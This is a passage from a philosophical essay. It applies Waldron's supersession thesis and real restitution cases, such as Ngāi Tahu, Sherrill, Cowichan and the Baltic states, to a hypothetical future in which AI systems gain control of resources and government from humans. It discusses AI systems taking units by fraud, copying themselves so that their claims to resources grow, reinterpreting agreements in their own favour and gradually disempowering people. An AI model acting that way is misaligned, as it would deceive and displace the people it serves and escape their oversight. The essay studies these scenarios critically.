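People might hope to protect their claims through an agreement with AI systems. Waldron had left open whether a treaty could protect a claim from supersession, and he took up the question in *The Half-Life of Treaties*, which is about the Treaty of Waitangi that Māori chiefs signed with the British Crown in 1840. On a common reading, the chiefs gave up sovereignty but kept something like their authority as chiefs. Waldron quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1870 that "no treaty is fit to be perpetual" and thought nations should make treaties only for limited periods.

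Under the international law doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus* ("while things stand thus"), a state can sometimes withdraw from a treaty because circumstances have changed. Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this only if the change is fundamental, the parties didn't foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state also can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty. Waldron calls this a "clean hands" rule.

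Waldron is most interested in the change in people's ideas of what a government should be. From 1535, Ottoman rulers granted Europeans in Turkey privileges, including immunity from most local courts. In 1914 Turkey declared these obsolete because they were incompatible with a modern state's authority over its own territory, and by 1923 the Western powers had largely agreed. Waldron suggests that a similar change may have made the guarantee of chiefly authority in New Zealand "fairly meaningless now". He calls this a thought experiment and doesn't urge the government to repudiate the treaty. Bennett and Roughan (2006), in *Rebus Sic Stantibus and the Treaty of Waitangi*, reply that he misreads what international law suggests about treaties between cultures, and they look to the values of Māori customary law for guidance on whether the treaty is still relevant.

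The Turkish example doesn't fit the Māori case well. Turkey was escaping privileges that powerful foreigners held on its territory, whereas the Treaty of Waitangi protects the weaker party from the stronger. An agreement that protected people from AI systems would be much more like the Treaty of Waitangi.

Suppose that in year five AI systems agree that no court judgment will take effect until a human official has spent an hour checking it. They decide 1,000 cases a day, so the checks require 125 officials working eight hours each. By year forty they decide a million cases a day, and the checks require 125,000 officials. The AI systems say the agreement is obsolete.

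Article 62 governs treaties between states, so it could apply here only by analogy, but it gives people a good reply. People asked for the checks because they expected AI systems to take over more and more of the courts' work, so the change was foreseen and the AI systems can't use it to escape their obligation. The AI systems could fairly say that the burden has grown a thousandfold, but they would have to meet the other conditions too. If the real difficulty is a shortage of officials, and the AI systems caused it by closing law schools they had promised to keep open, the clean hands rule also counts against them.

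Waldron's reading of that rule would give people less protection. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a government can never escape a treaty by citing a change in its own policy. Waldron thinks this is far too strict. East Germany left the Warsaw Pact in 1990 after political changes it had partly brought about itself, and he thinks it was surely entitled to leave. If he is right, AI systems could help change what everyone expected of a court and then cite the new expectations as a reason to drop the checks, provided they broke no promise along the way.

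The doctrine could also work in people's favour. The peace treaty with Japan after the Second World War recognised that Japan could not then afford full reparations. Some have since argued that Japan's recovery was a fundamental change, so it should no longer be able to use the treaty as a defence against claims. Similarly, if people signed away control in year ten because both sides expected them to stay prosperous, but were going hungry by year forty, they could argue that the agreement no longer bound them.

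Both sides might prefer to reinterpret an agreement instead of ending it. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori grievances, says that the treaty can adapt to new circumstances. Waldron worries that the interpreters' own ideas of fairness would then decide the outcome, instead of the treaty. This would be dangerous for people if the interpreters were AI systems, since they might decide that a monthly summary counted as checking every judgment. American law has a principle that courts should, where possible, read treaties with Indigenous peoples in line with the interests and expectations of the weaker party. The same principle would help people in year forty, but only if the interpreters were willing to apply it. Agreements that lasted for limited periods, as Mill proposed, would probably suit people even less, because they would have less to bargain with at each renewal.

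## What would still be owed, and to whom, if control could not be returned?

Suppose that need, attachment or some other change did entitle AI systems to keep everything they took by fraud in version A. People might still have a claim to compensation. A man who takes his neighbour's car and wrecks it can't give it back, but he still owes her for the car and for the taxis she took without it.

### Repair without return

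In *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, Caleb Harrison argues that Waldron's thesis threatens only claims to restitution. Restitution lets the rightful owner demand a thing back from whoever holds it now, even if the holder is innocent and she is no worse off without it. Reparation is owed for an injury, and only the wrongdoer can settle it. If a third group compensated G for everything it lost when F raided its waterhole, F would still owe G reparation. The drought may entitle F to stay, but it doesn't undo the harm F did while water was plentiful.

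Harrison suggests several repairs that stop short of return. The wrongdoers could pay into a fund, reserve government posts for the group they wronged, or help it buy back land as it comes up for sale. They could also begin with an apology and reforms, and transfer land later if circumstances allowed. In year forty, AI systems could give people first refusal on any unit that a system wanted to sell. An apology would put no one's survival at risk, even if nobody could spare any resources.

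An apology from a system that can write any sentence on request would be worth very little. Opening its records would be harder to fake, and would let people find out how the fraud worked and who gained from it.

Harrison calls claims to reparation "quite robust to changes in circumstance", but his account allows an exception. If every resource were depleted until everyone was equally poor, people born afterwards would have been just as poor without the theft. They would have no injury to be repaired, though they might still be entitled to the stolen land.

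The rule that only the wrongdoer can make reparation could also hurt people in version C. If legislators wronged them by giving their units away, the governments owe the reparation, and the AI systems only hold what they received. Once supersession ended the duty to return the units, the systems might owe nothing, and the governments might lack the means to make reparation.

### How large would the debt be?

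In his 2022 reply to critics, Waldron separates four claims that an injustice can create:

- restitution
- damages for the original act
- a further sum for leaving those damages unpaid, like interest on a loan
- a further sum for each period in which the wrongdoer unjustly keeps the thing, since each period is a new injustice

Supersession ends the claim to restitution. Compensation for keeping the thing also stops growing, because keeping it is no longer unjust. But the wrongdoer still owes everything that has already built up, and interest continues on whatever is unpaid.

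Suppose the fraud in version A did damage worth 10 units, and each further year of dispossession adds 1. If supersession occurs in year twenty, the AI systems owe 10 for the fraud and 20 for the years since, or 30 in total. At 3% interest a year, the debt reaches about 54 by year forty if interest starts in year twenty, or about 81 if it runs from the beginning.

In this invented example, if the AI systems paid the 54 in actual units, people would hold 64 of the 100, and compensation would give back most of what supersession had let the systems keep. By year fifty-eight, the debt would exceed the 90 units the systems hold. This fits badly with Waldron's view that justice is mainly about the people and resources that exist now. He could limit the interest, or he could say that present need restricts payment just as it restricts return. The second answer seems right, because if it would be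 wrong to starve AI claimants of energy to return a power station, it would be just as wrong to do so to pay a debt.

The size of the payment would depend on why the claim to return had lapsed. If AI claimants needed all 90 units to survive, they would have almost nothing to pay with, and payment would have to wait. If they kept the units only because they were attached to them, they could pay out of income. Suppose the 90 units produced goods worth 4.5 units a year beyond what the systems needed. The claimants could then clear a debt of 54 units in twelve years without giving up any of the 90.

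AI systems might argue that people had made their own losses worse, for example by squandering the 10 units they kept. Courts often reduce injured people's damages if their own carelessness added to the harm. Miller (2024), in *Compensation for Historic Injustice*, accepts that the same principle could apply to groups, but he gives four reasons for caution. The wrong may have destroyed the victims' capacity to act together, or traumatised them so badly that they made poor decisions. A prudent response might have required them to break a deeply rooted moral rule of their culture, or to risk severe injustice to a minority in the group. The first reason would be especially relevant in year forty. If AI systems had hollowed out the institutions through which people made joint decisions, they would have little basis for blaming people for failing to agree on an investment plan.

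### Payment from whoever runs the economy

In the nineteenth century, some mining companies paid their workers in tokens that only the company shop accepted, so the companies decided what a token would buy, whatever its face value. AI systems that controlled most production would be in a similar position. They could credit everyone with a generous sum and then raise prices, or refuse to sell the things people most wanted, such as land and power stations.

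People would therefore do better to ask for payment in things whose value the debtor couldn't easily change, such as a fixed quantity of electricity and food, or some of the units themselves. They would also need a court that could enforce the debt, and they might not have one if AI systems ran the courts.

Money is a poor remedy for a loss of self-government. Suppose a country bars a woman from voting for twenty years and then sends her a cheque. That may be the best it can do about the elections she missed, since they can't be held again, but it doesn't give the country the right to bar her from the next one. Similarly, AI systems could owe people compensation for their years without a say, but paying it wouldn't entitle the systems to go on ruling them.

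In a footnote, Harrison adds that supersession is less likely to block the return of sovereignty than the return of property. Taking away the land people live on can threaten their lives, but changing who makes the laws usually doesn't. This supports returning self-government even if AI systems keep all the units, as long as somebody keeps running the power grids and hospitals. Reserved government posts would be a much weaker substitute, because AI systems that gave people a tenth of the seats in a parliament could still outvote them on everything.

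### Claims of people born later

Some of the original victims would still be alive in year 40, but probably none would be in year 140. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (Lambrecht 2025) compares two accounts of how people born after a wrong could have a claim to redress. The first requires that the wrongful act injured the claimant, usually by making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The second requires only that the act wronged her. For example, a man who secretly sleeps in a stranger's bed while she is away, and leaves no trace, has wronged her without making her any worse off.

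Harrison's argument relies on the first account, which faces the non-identity problem. Suppose AI systems took a power station by fraud, a town grew up around it, and two people met there. Without the fraud, they would not have met, and their granddaughter, born in year 120, would not have existed. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say the fraud made her worse off. Lambrecht thinks this applies to everyone born long enough after a large historic injustice, because even a small change in when their parents conceived them would have produced different people.

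We could instead define injury as falling below the level needed for a minimally good life. Then it wouldn't matter whether the woman would have existed without the fraud. But Lambrecht points out that an ordinary theft from a comfortable person would no longer count as an injury. This definition would also let AI systems end the claims of later generations by keeping everyone comfortable. People would have a claim in absolute disempowerment but none in relative disempowerment, however much control they had lost.

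The first account also has a causal problem. Suppose the woman is poor. If AI systems hadn't taken the units by fraud, people might have sold them under competitive pressure, as in version B, and she might have been just as poor. The fraud then seems to have made no difference to her poverty. We could require only that the fraud contributed to her poverty, but Lambrecht thinks this standard makes people responsible for far too much. Suppose a man blocks your driveway, so you take a bus, and a terrorist bombs it. The man who blocked your driveway contributed to your injuries. He owes you something for the trespass, but surely not for the injuries.

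The second account avoids both problems, because it doesn't compare the woman's life with any other. One objection is that she would have agreed to the fraud if anyone could have asked her, since she owes her existence to it. Most people think a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient's life doesn't violate his rights, because he would have agreed to the surgery. Lambrecht replies that a right lets its holder decide for herself, so she hasn't waived it just because she would. He adds that people have strong moral reasons not to consent to terrible wrongs against their ancestors. This second reply is convincing about slavery but less so about a financial fraud, since many people would probably accept that their great-grandparents had been swindled if the alternative was never to have been born.

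### Can an old fraud wrong someone not yet born?

Lambrecht's argument works only if the past act wronged people born later. In *Reparations, Relational Equality, and Causation* (2026), he describes three ways this might happen but doesn't commit to any of them.

The philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that some acts wrong a whole type of person. American slavery treated Black people as inferior, and so it also wronged Black people who weren't yet born. A takeover could wrong future people in the same way if AI systems excluded people on the grounds that humans were unfit to govern. But a fraud need not express any view of humanity, just as swindling one farmer doesn't insult all future farmers.

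Sanderson's point about continuing wrongs provides a second way. Colonisers who go on suppressing a people's political institutions violate the rights of each new generation. This fits self-government well but helps much less with resources, because supersession would already have ended any right that a woman born in year 120 could claim to the 90 units.

The third way treats people as representatives of family lines. Janna Thompson, who developed this idea, argues that some injustices wrong everyone in a line, including later members, because they attack the family itself. Selling enslaved parents away from their children was clearly an injustice of this kind, but defrauding a parent's employer of a power station would not be.

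The second account therefore supports the claim to self-government far more strongly than the claim to the units. Lambrecht thinks part of the remedy is to assure people of their equal moral standing, and that they needn't prove the old injustice lowered it. In year 140 this could mean giving people a secure vote and publicly admitting that their exclusion was wrong, but the account wouldn't determine whether to pay them 54 units or 5.

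Later generations would have a better claim to resources if the original debt was still unpaid. Suppose AI systems owed money to the parents of the woman born in year 120. If they had paid in year 121, she might have grown up richer. She already existed by then, so the non-identity problem doesn't prevent her from complaining about the failure to pay. Heyd (2024), in *Group (Non) Identity and Historical Justice*, warns that the problem can return, since a continuing injustice also affects which children people have. But that only prevents her from complaining about failures before her conception. She might also inherit the debt, as she would inherit a savings account, without having to show that anyone had injured her.

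Records could make inherited claims easier to trace than in most disputes over historic injustice. If computers had logged every transfer, people in year 140 might know exactly who had lost which unit. They still wouldn't know what the owner would have done with it, but heirs can inherit a claim to an unpaid debt without knowing that.

But inheritance would divide the money very unequally. If a thousand families owned half of the 90 units when AI systems took them, their heirs might collect half the debt. The descendants of people who owned nothing would receive nothing, although they too had lost their say in how the world was run.

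### Humanity as a creditor

Paying humanity as a group would avoid this result. A debt of 54 units divided equally among 10 billion people would come to 5.4 units per billion people. A group can also outlive its members, so it could hold a claim for centuries even if no individual did.

Truccone (2024), in *Responding to historical injustices*, defends Indigenous peoples' claims to redress for the Conquest of the Desert, a series of nineteenth-century military campaigns in Argentina. He argues that such claims hold if the wronged group has survived, even if today's claimants do not belong to exactly the same entity as the victims. Humanity would meet this condition as long as there were people left to make a claim.

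Heyd is more sceptical about groups. Some exist only because of the wrong for which they seek compensation, and his main example is African Americans, whose community formed through slavery. Others existed before the wrong but have changed so much that their present members identify with the group as it is now rather than as it was then. Humanity is far older than any AI system, so only the second problem might apply to it. By year 200, people might think of themselves as guests in an AI civilisation and find the idea of governing themselves as strange as we find the customs of ancient Sparta.

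This wouldn't obviously cancel a debt. If a supplier defrauds a typewriter company, the company can still collect after it has switched to making software. Heyd would answer that a firm has accounts of its own, whereas the well-being of a people is only the well-being of its members. That is a good reason to doubt that a group can be injured separately from its members, but a group doesn't need feelings to own things.

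A more serious difficulty is that the 100 units belonged to individuals, firms and states, not to humanity as a whole. Humanity has no treasury to receive a payment and no government to agree to a settlement. Nations are more plausible claimants, since many own land and have parliaments, and they were the ones that governed themselves.

Even a nation may no longer have an obvious representative. Waldron has doubts about handing old rights back to Māori tribes, and he raises a similar doubt about money when he asks whether urban Māori organisations should share in any compensation for lost fishing rights. If a human parliament merely approved decisions made elsewhere by year forty, paying each person directly would be safer than paying the parliament.

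Some claimants might not have human bodies. Suppose a woman loses a unit to fraud in year five and later has her mind copied into a computer. If she survives the transfer, as Bostrom and Shulman think a mind can, she keeps her claim. If the original woman also goes on living, two people remember the loss, but the AI systems still owe only one debt, so the two would have to share the repayment. Someone who gradually altered her mind or body would also keep her claim, as a creditor does when her character changes. Her descendants could still be her heirs even if they had little in common with people today, since people can leave money to anyone they like.

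If anyone can be an heir, though, AI systems trained on human writing might call themselves humanity's heirs to try to cancel their debt to it. A son who owes his mother money and inherits everything she has ends up owing the money to himself, so the debt disappears. But a son with sisters doesn't inherit everything, and many legal systems stop a killer from inheriting from his victim. As long as there were people left, AI systems that had defrauded humanity would have a very poor claim to be its heirs.

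### The debts of copied and retrained systems

Suppose the system that committed the fraud was deleted in year thirty. On Harrison's account, no wrongdoer would be left to make reparation. If supersession had also ended the claim to restitution, people could claim nothing from the systems that now held the units, unless AI systems inherited their predecessors' debts.

Retraining is the easier case. If a system kept the same units and role after retraining, it should keep its debts, even if its new values would never have allowed the fraud. Otherwise any system could escape its debts by arranging to be retrained. A company likewise still has to pay its old bills after it replaces its managers and changes its policies.

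If a system that owes 54 units makes nine copies of itself, people shouldn't be able to collect 540. The fairest rule may be for the debt to follow the assets, so that each of the 90 units carries a debt of 0.6, whichever copy holds it. A copy that received no units would owe no money, though it might still owe people an honest account of what it remembered. But a system from another developer that had bought its unit in good faith would have wronged nobody, so on Harrison's account it would owe no reparation.

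Heyd suggests that a state can remain responsible for what it did long ago because it is still the same state, even if nobody alive has a right against it. An AI system that ran for centuries might be responsible in the same way. It could then have a duty to preserve the evidence of the fraud, or to help people generally, without owing anyone a particular sum.

The debt might also pass to AI systems that succeed the wrongdoer in a looser sense, without being copies or retrained versions of it. Truccone argues that people who claim to continue a group, and accept the goods its earlier members left them, can't consistently disown the group when those same members also left them evils. A new generation of AI systems that ran the courts and held units because its predecessors had done so would be accepting the goods, so by Truccone's reasoning it would have to accept the debt as well.

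The successors might reply that they hold the units because they need them now, regardless of who had them before. This reply would be consistent, and supersession based on need would allow it, but it would justify keeping only what they needed. If they needed 30 units and held 90, they would have to find another reason for keeping the other 60. If the reason was that their predecessors had left them those units, they would have to take on the debt too.

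## How have real claims fared after decades or centuries?

Governments and courts have decided claims far older than forty years. Judges rarely speak of supersession, but they ask similar questions about how long the claimant waited, what the present holders have built, and who would suffer if the land were returned. Disputes in New Zealand, the United States, Canada and the Baltic states have had very different outcomes.

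### An apology and five dollars an acre

Between 1844 and 1864 the British Crown bought most of New Zealand's South Island from Ngāi Tahu, the tribe that lived there. According to Waldron, the Waitangi Tribunal reported in 1991 that the Crown had acquired 34 million acres for just over £14,750 and left the tribe 35,000 acres. The price was about a tenth of a penny an acre. The Tribunal found that the Crown had acted unconscionably and repeatedly broken the Treaty of Waitangi.

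These were sales on paper, as in version B of the 100-unit example. But Ngāi Tahu had sold on the understanding that officials would set aside adequate reserves, and they didn't. The chief Matiaha Tiramōrehu complained in 1849, and the tribe kept up the claim for almost 150 years.

The Ngāi Tahu Claims Settlement Act of 1998 gave the tribe an apology, NZ$170 million, and the right of first refusal when the Crown sells certain land. Harrison suggests first refusal as one form of repair. The money comes to about NZ$5 for each acre lost. The tribe recovered only a small part of its loss, which is estimated to be in the billions.

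Private land stayed with its owners. Since 1993 the law has generally barred the Tribunal from recommending its return, and governments have said that settling one grievance should not create another. This resembles Waldron's argument from New Zealand's larger population, but the needs of today's population can't explain why the tribe received so little. Much of the South Island is mountain and sheep country where hardly anyone lives, and the Crown could have paid far more without making anyone homeless.

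### When delay defeats a claim

Most legal systems limit how long people may wait before they sue. Some statutes set a fixed deadline. Laches, a more flexible doctrine in English and American law, lets a court refuse a remedy if the claimant's unreasonable delay would make it unfair to the other side. Neither rule implies that the defendant was in the right.

The US Supreme Court relied partly on laches in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005). The Oneidas once had a reservation of about 300,000 acres in New York State but lost nearly all of it, partly through sales to the state that broke federal law. In 1997 and 1998 they bought some of it back on the open market, including plots in the city of Sherrill that the tribe had last held in 1805. They argued that these plots were sovereign territory again, so the city couldn't tax them.

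Eight of the nine justices disagreed. New York had governed the area for two centuries, almost everyone living there was non-Indian, and scattered pockets of tribal jurisdiction would upset the neighbours' settled expectations. The Oneidas could own the land, but they had waited too long to revive their sovereignty by buying it.

The complaint about delay is the weaker part of this reasoning. When the Oneidas sued in 1970 over an earlier sale, the lower federal courts held that they had no power to hear the case, and it could go ahead only after a Supreme Court ruling in 1974. It seems harsh to blame a claimant for years when the courts would not hear its claim. The appeal to changed circumstances is closer to Waldron's argument, but he relies mainly on need, and a tax exemption for a few plots did not put anyone's home at risk.

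Claims to compensation at first seemed safe, as Harrison's distinction between reparation and restitution would suggest. In 1985 the Court had allowed the Oneidas to seek damages for an illegal sale, and *Sherrill* left that decision standing. But three months after *Sherrill*, a federal appeals court applied it to the Cayuga, another people in New York, and threw out an award of about $248 million, most of it interest. Such claims may still be robust as a matter of justice.

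In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a large part of eastern Oklahoma, including most of Tulsa, was still a Creek reservation for the purposes of federal criminal law. Congress had promised the Creeks this land in the 1830s and had never passed a law ending the reservation. Oklahoma had prosecuted crimes there for about a century as though the reservation no longer existed, but the majority held that ignoring the promise for so long did not repeal it.

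In *Sherrill* the Court asked what remedy would be fair after so long, whereas in *McGirt* it asked whether the reservation still existed in law, and delay has little bearing on that. The Creeks' claim was probably also easier to accept because it changed who could prosecute certain crimes without taking anyone's house. People in year forty would be in a position like the Creeks' only if they had a law, never repealed, that promised them a say in government, rather than just a general sense that humans used to be in charge.

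### A village under warehouses

The Canadian dispute is still before the courts. The Cowichan once had a village called Tl'uqtinus on the Fraser River, in what is now Richmond, British Columbia. Colonel Richard Moody, the colonial official responsible for setting up reserves, should have protected it. Instead he bought large parts of it himself and tried to hide this by using an agent, according to The Tyee's *Precedent Setting Cowichan Tribes v Canada Case* (2025). He acted much like the trusted adviser who secretly works for the buyer.

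In August 2025, after a 513-day trial, Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court declared that the Cowichan held Aboriginal title, a collective right to land based on having occupied it before British rule. The title covers about 732 of the roughly 1,846 acres they had claimed, according to Municipal Information Network's *City of Richmond appeals Cowichan ruling* (2025). No Canadian court had previously declared Aboriginal title over privately owned land.

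Richmond had argued that the claim came too late. OKT Law's *The Historic Cowichan Decision* (2025) explains why this argument failed. The Cowichan had never accepted the sales, and colonial rule had made it extremely hard for them to pursue a claim. Richmond had done little in reliance on the delay, since most of its land there was empty. It also couldn't say that it had paid a fair price in good faith, because it had bought the land for nominal sums in tax sales.

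Justice Young declared most of the federal and city titles in the area invalid, but suspended the declaration for 18 months so the parties could arrange a transfer. The private titles stand for now. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel them, and she ordered the province to negotiate with the Cowichan about them. Until the status of the private titles is resolved, the Cowichan can't use their own title in ways that conflict with the private owners' rights. This is close to dormant supersession, except that the judge still regards the original grants as an unjustified infringement.

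Some private owners say the ruling has already harmed them. Montrose, a company with warehouses in the area, asked the court to reopen the trial, saying that a lender and a prospective tenant had backed out of a new project because of the ruling. It produced no evidence from either. Mondaq's *B.C. Court Dismisses Private Landowner's Application To Reopen Trial Declaring Aboriginal* reports that Justice Young refused the request in June 2026, partly because it came too late. In *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), she found that Montrose had known about the Cowichan's claim since at least 2016.

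The Cowichan claim succeeded after nearly 150 years, while Montrose's objection failed after about ten. What each party did in the meantime helps explain the difference. The chief of the Cowichan Tribes testified that her people had been trying to resolve the claim all that time and had been obstructed at every turn, whereas Montrose could have asked to join the case years earlier.

The ruling may be overturned on appeal. All the parties have appealed, with the defendants asking for the claim to be dismissed and the Cowichan asking for the rest of the land, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Aboriginal Title Litigation*. John Carpay, who attacks the ruling in his column *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners' property titles*, says the main arguments will take place in November 2027.

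New Brunswick's highest court has held that judges can't declare Aboriginal title over private land. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal from that decision. It gave no reasons, and declining to hear an appeal doesn't mean that it agreed with the decision, although CityNews' *Aboriginal title can't apply to private land, Supreme Court of Canada decides* (2026) treats the matter as settled.

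### Fifty years under Soviet rule

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were independent countries until the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. When they broke away in 1991, they claimed to be restoring their lost sovereignty, not founding new states. The legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury, whom Waldron quotes, notes that other states' attitudes to this claim "varied sharply". The United States had never recognised the annexation and had let Baltic diplomats keep working in Washington. In September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, the Soviet government recognised the three countries' independence.

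This case is the closest to the 100-unit example. The claim was about self-government and went unresolved for about fifty years, and many people alive at the end of that period could remember its start.

Circumstances had also changed in those fifty years. Estonians fell from nearly nine in ten of their country's population in the 1930s to about six in ten in 1989, mainly because many people had moved there from elsewhere in the Soviet Union. If population growth alone could supersede a claim to sovereignty, this might have been enough. But the newcomers could stay in their homes under an Estonian government, so they did not need a Soviet one.

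Restoration still hurt some of the newcomers badly. Estonia and Latvia gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens before the annexation and to their descendants. Hundreds of thousands of others, including many born there, had to apply for citizenship and could not vote in national elections until they got it. Lithuania, which had fewer newcomers, offered citizenship to nearly all its residents. This seems fairer, because the newcomers' children had no more to do with the annexation than the raiders' children had to do with the raid. If people recovered control in year forty, they would face the same choice about any AI claimants living among them.

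Estonia also returned houses and farms to their former owners or their heirs. Its 1991 law on ownership reform required that this not cause new injustice, but tenants who had lived in a house for decades could still end up with a private landlord they had never chosen.

### Why some claims lasted

These four disputes are known because somebody kept the claim alive long enough for a court or government to answer it. Peoples who died out or gave up usually leave no judgment, so the disputes can suggest what helps a claim survive but can't show how often claims survive.

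The Crown's own deeds and correspondence helped Ngāi Tahu by showing what the Crown had promised. Peoples without deeds have to prove their case in other ways. The Nuchatlaht, a small First Nation claiming 201 square kilometres of an island off British Columbia, pointed to 8,386 trees from which people had taken bark or wood, some as early as 1541.

The trial judge thought this proved little about the interior, and granted title to less than 12 square kilometres. In April 2026 an appeal court granted title to all 201. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht title case heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court will now decide, probably in 2027. The Nuchatlaht claim no private land, so the decision may not settle the Cowichan dispute. But the case does show that even with good evidence, a claim depends on how judges interpret it. People in year forty might have a perfect log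 of every transfer and still lose if AI judges decided what the log proved.

Each claimant also had an organisation that could pass the claim on, such as a tribal council or the Baltic legations abroad. Protest made it harder to say that they had accepted their loss. But the Oneidas had an organisation and had protested too, and they lost in *Sherrill*, so organisation and protest are not enough.

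Access to a court or tribunal may matter more. New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 but let it examine earlier events only from 1985. Ngāi Tahu filed their claim the next year. From 1927 to 1951, Canadian law made it an offence to raise money for Indigenous land claims without the government's permission.

Claimants also did better when the present holders had less to lose. The Cowichan won back mostly empty land, and the Creeks regained a legal boundary without displacing anyone. Ngāi Tahu got no private farms. This pattern fits supersession fairly well, but it would also appear if judges and politicians avoided decisions that would anger many voters. These cases can't separate the two explanations, because courts consider what they think people will accept as well as what is just.

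### Playing by the neighbours' rules

The Cowichan and the Nuchatlaht appeal to old titles in countries that take old titles seriously. Burke Hendrix thinks they are entitled to do so, even if supersession is correct in principle. Countries such as Canada and the United States let families keep inherited land and fortunes, however unequal the result and however much others need them. He argues that as long as these countries allow this, Indigenous peoples may make claims on the same terms, whether or not they would choose those terms for an ideal society. Waldron accepts that the legal system often leaves them little choice but to make their claims this way.

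This is close to Reibold's complaint about states that invoke equality only against Indigenous land. A group can reasonably object to being the only one denied the benefits of a rule, even a bad one. The objection would no longer apply if the state abolished the rule for everyone.

People could therefore use Hendrix's argument only if AI systems honored old claims among themselves. AI systems that enforced decades-old contracts with one another could hardly dismiss humanity's titles in version A as too old. But people could not accuse them of a double standard if they reassigned every power station each year to whichever system could use it best. In version B the argument would help the AI systems instead, because they would have the contracts.

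### Who would hear the case?

All these claimants needed help from people in power, who often belonged to the group that had gained from the wrong. New Zealand's Parliament, in which Māori were a minority, passed the Ngāi Tahu settlement. A judge in British Columbia ruled against her own province. The legislators and the judge had reasons to listen, since they shared a country with the claimants and had grown up with much the same ideas about theft and broken promises.

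People in year forty might have to take their claim to AI systems that had no such reasons. The Baltic states had sympathetic governments abroad, and the Soviet Union, which had annexed them, was falling apart, so they did not have to rely on its conscience. Humanity as a whole would have no foreign government to turn to.

That would change if, as Jedlička expects, the loss of control varied from place to place. Countries still governed by people could refuse to recognise AI rule elsewhere and shelter its exiles, as the United States did for the Baltic diplomats. They might have to do this for decades, since the American policy was in place for 51 years before the Baltic states were free.

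## Does the prospect of fading claims call for early action?

Ngāi Tahu, the Oneidas and the Baltic states were all trying to recover something they had already lost. In the 100-unit example, people start with control of everything and can decide how much to hand over. Waldron considered a similar situation in 2004, when Israeli settlements were still being built. Some settlers hoped their presence would become legitimate in time, and their opponents wanted to stop them quickly because they feared that it would.

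### An injustice still in progress

Waldron thinks the prospect of supersession doesn't excuse committing or tolerating an injustice. People should stop an injustice if they can, and if it has already happened, they should do everything possible to reverse it at once. The chance that its results will have become just in a few decades is "not even the scintilla of a reason" for leaving them alone. A man who steals a bicycle in the morning can't refuse to return it that afternoon on the grounds that he will be attached to it by next year.

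The prospect of fading claims may even strengthen the case for acting early. Waldron points out that victims who can foresee their claim lapsing have one more cause for despair, which makes the injustice worse while it lasts. A more practical reason is that early restoration is less likely to hurt innocent parties. If a fraud came to light in year ten, before anyone depended on the units that AI systems gained by it, returning them would hurt only the systems that took them. By year forty, the same return might hurt AI claimants who had done nothing wrong, or families who had bought homes from the systems in good faith.

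Governments have a particular duty to act early, because people rely on the law to judge what they may keep. Bentham saw that the law creates expectations that lawmakers may later have to respect, and Waldron concludes that a state should therefore avoid supporting a doubtful possession in the first place. If a legislature let AI systems register land in their own names in year three, it could repeal the law in year four with little disruption. By year forty, repeal would also affect banks that had lent money against those titles and pension funds that had bought some of them.

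The duty to stop an injustice applies only if there is one, and in version B, perhaps nobody has wronged anyone by year ten. People who want to slow the sales would then have to appeal to prudence, or to Rawls's point that institutions should keep background conditions fair.

Even a real injustice may be hard to spot. A loss of 2.25 units a year is easy to miss, unlike a settlement going up on the next hill. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. It suggests tracking these reductions over time, as a medical study follows the same patients for years.

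### Rewards for holding on

Many people object that Waldron's supersession thesis creates a moral hazard, because it rewards wrongdoers who keep what they took for long enough. Someone might therefore suggest that we publicly reject the thesis, even if it is correct, to deter future wrongs.

Waldron rejects the suggestion, comparing it to hanging an innocent man to deter worse criminals. When the drought comes, the raiders' children need water, and turning them away to discourage the next raid would also be unjust. He would rather do what justice requires and accept whatever incentives result.

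In a footnote, he admits that this answer depends on the view that we can't adjust the demands of justice to get a better system overall. Constructivists, by contrast, think of principles of justice as rules that people work out for living together, so it makes sense to ask how a rule would affect behaviour. In a related reply, Meyer and Waligore grant that any plausible public conception of justice may create some moral hazard, but think we can still judge one conception better than another by its incentives.

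Some courts already do something like this when they exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, partly to discourage illegal searches, even if a guilty person goes free. The judges don't pretend the evidence is false. But it would be monstrous to starve burglars' babies to deter burglary, however well it worked.

The answer seems to depend on what has changed. If innocent claimants need something to survive, Waldron is right that deterrence can't justify withholding it. But if a thief has merely become attached to what he stole, a public rule that he must return it anyway would remove one reason for stealing.

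Moral hazard can also arise when a wrongdoer fails to prepare for the future. In *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, Truccone supposes that future people in developing countries have a right to part of the world's carbon budget, the greenhouse gases that humanity can still emit. If industrialised countries use too much of it, and then can't meet their basic needs without emitting more, they may become entitled to more than their original share. A government that neglected to build clean power stations would then have secured a larger share for its citizens.

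An AI system that could create AI claimants wouldn't need decades of neglect for humanity's claims to fade, because it could copy itself until the copies needed everything it held. It would gain nothing by doing so if a public rule, announced in advance, put the units under human control and used them to meet the copies' needs.

This rule should satisfy both sides of the dispute, because the copies get what they need and their maker gets no reward. Threatening to let blameless copies run out of energy would be neither decent nor believable. But the rule deters only if the maker expects somebody to enforce it, so people would have to create an institution to do that while they still had the power.

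### How much does moral fading add?

People have a strong reason to act early even if their claims never fade, since they may lose the ability to take anything back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions would have no sensible reason to pay for rebuilding human skills, because it would cost too much when AI systems already did the work well. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for any real institution.

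Some invented numbers show what supersession adds. Suppose that early on, there is a 0.9 chance that people could reverse the transfer, and their claim is wholly valid. They can then expect to recover 0.9 of their loss by right (0.9 × 1). By year forty, the chance has fallen to 0.1 and only 0.4 of the claim is still valid, so that share is 0.04. If the claim hadn't faded, it would be 0.1.

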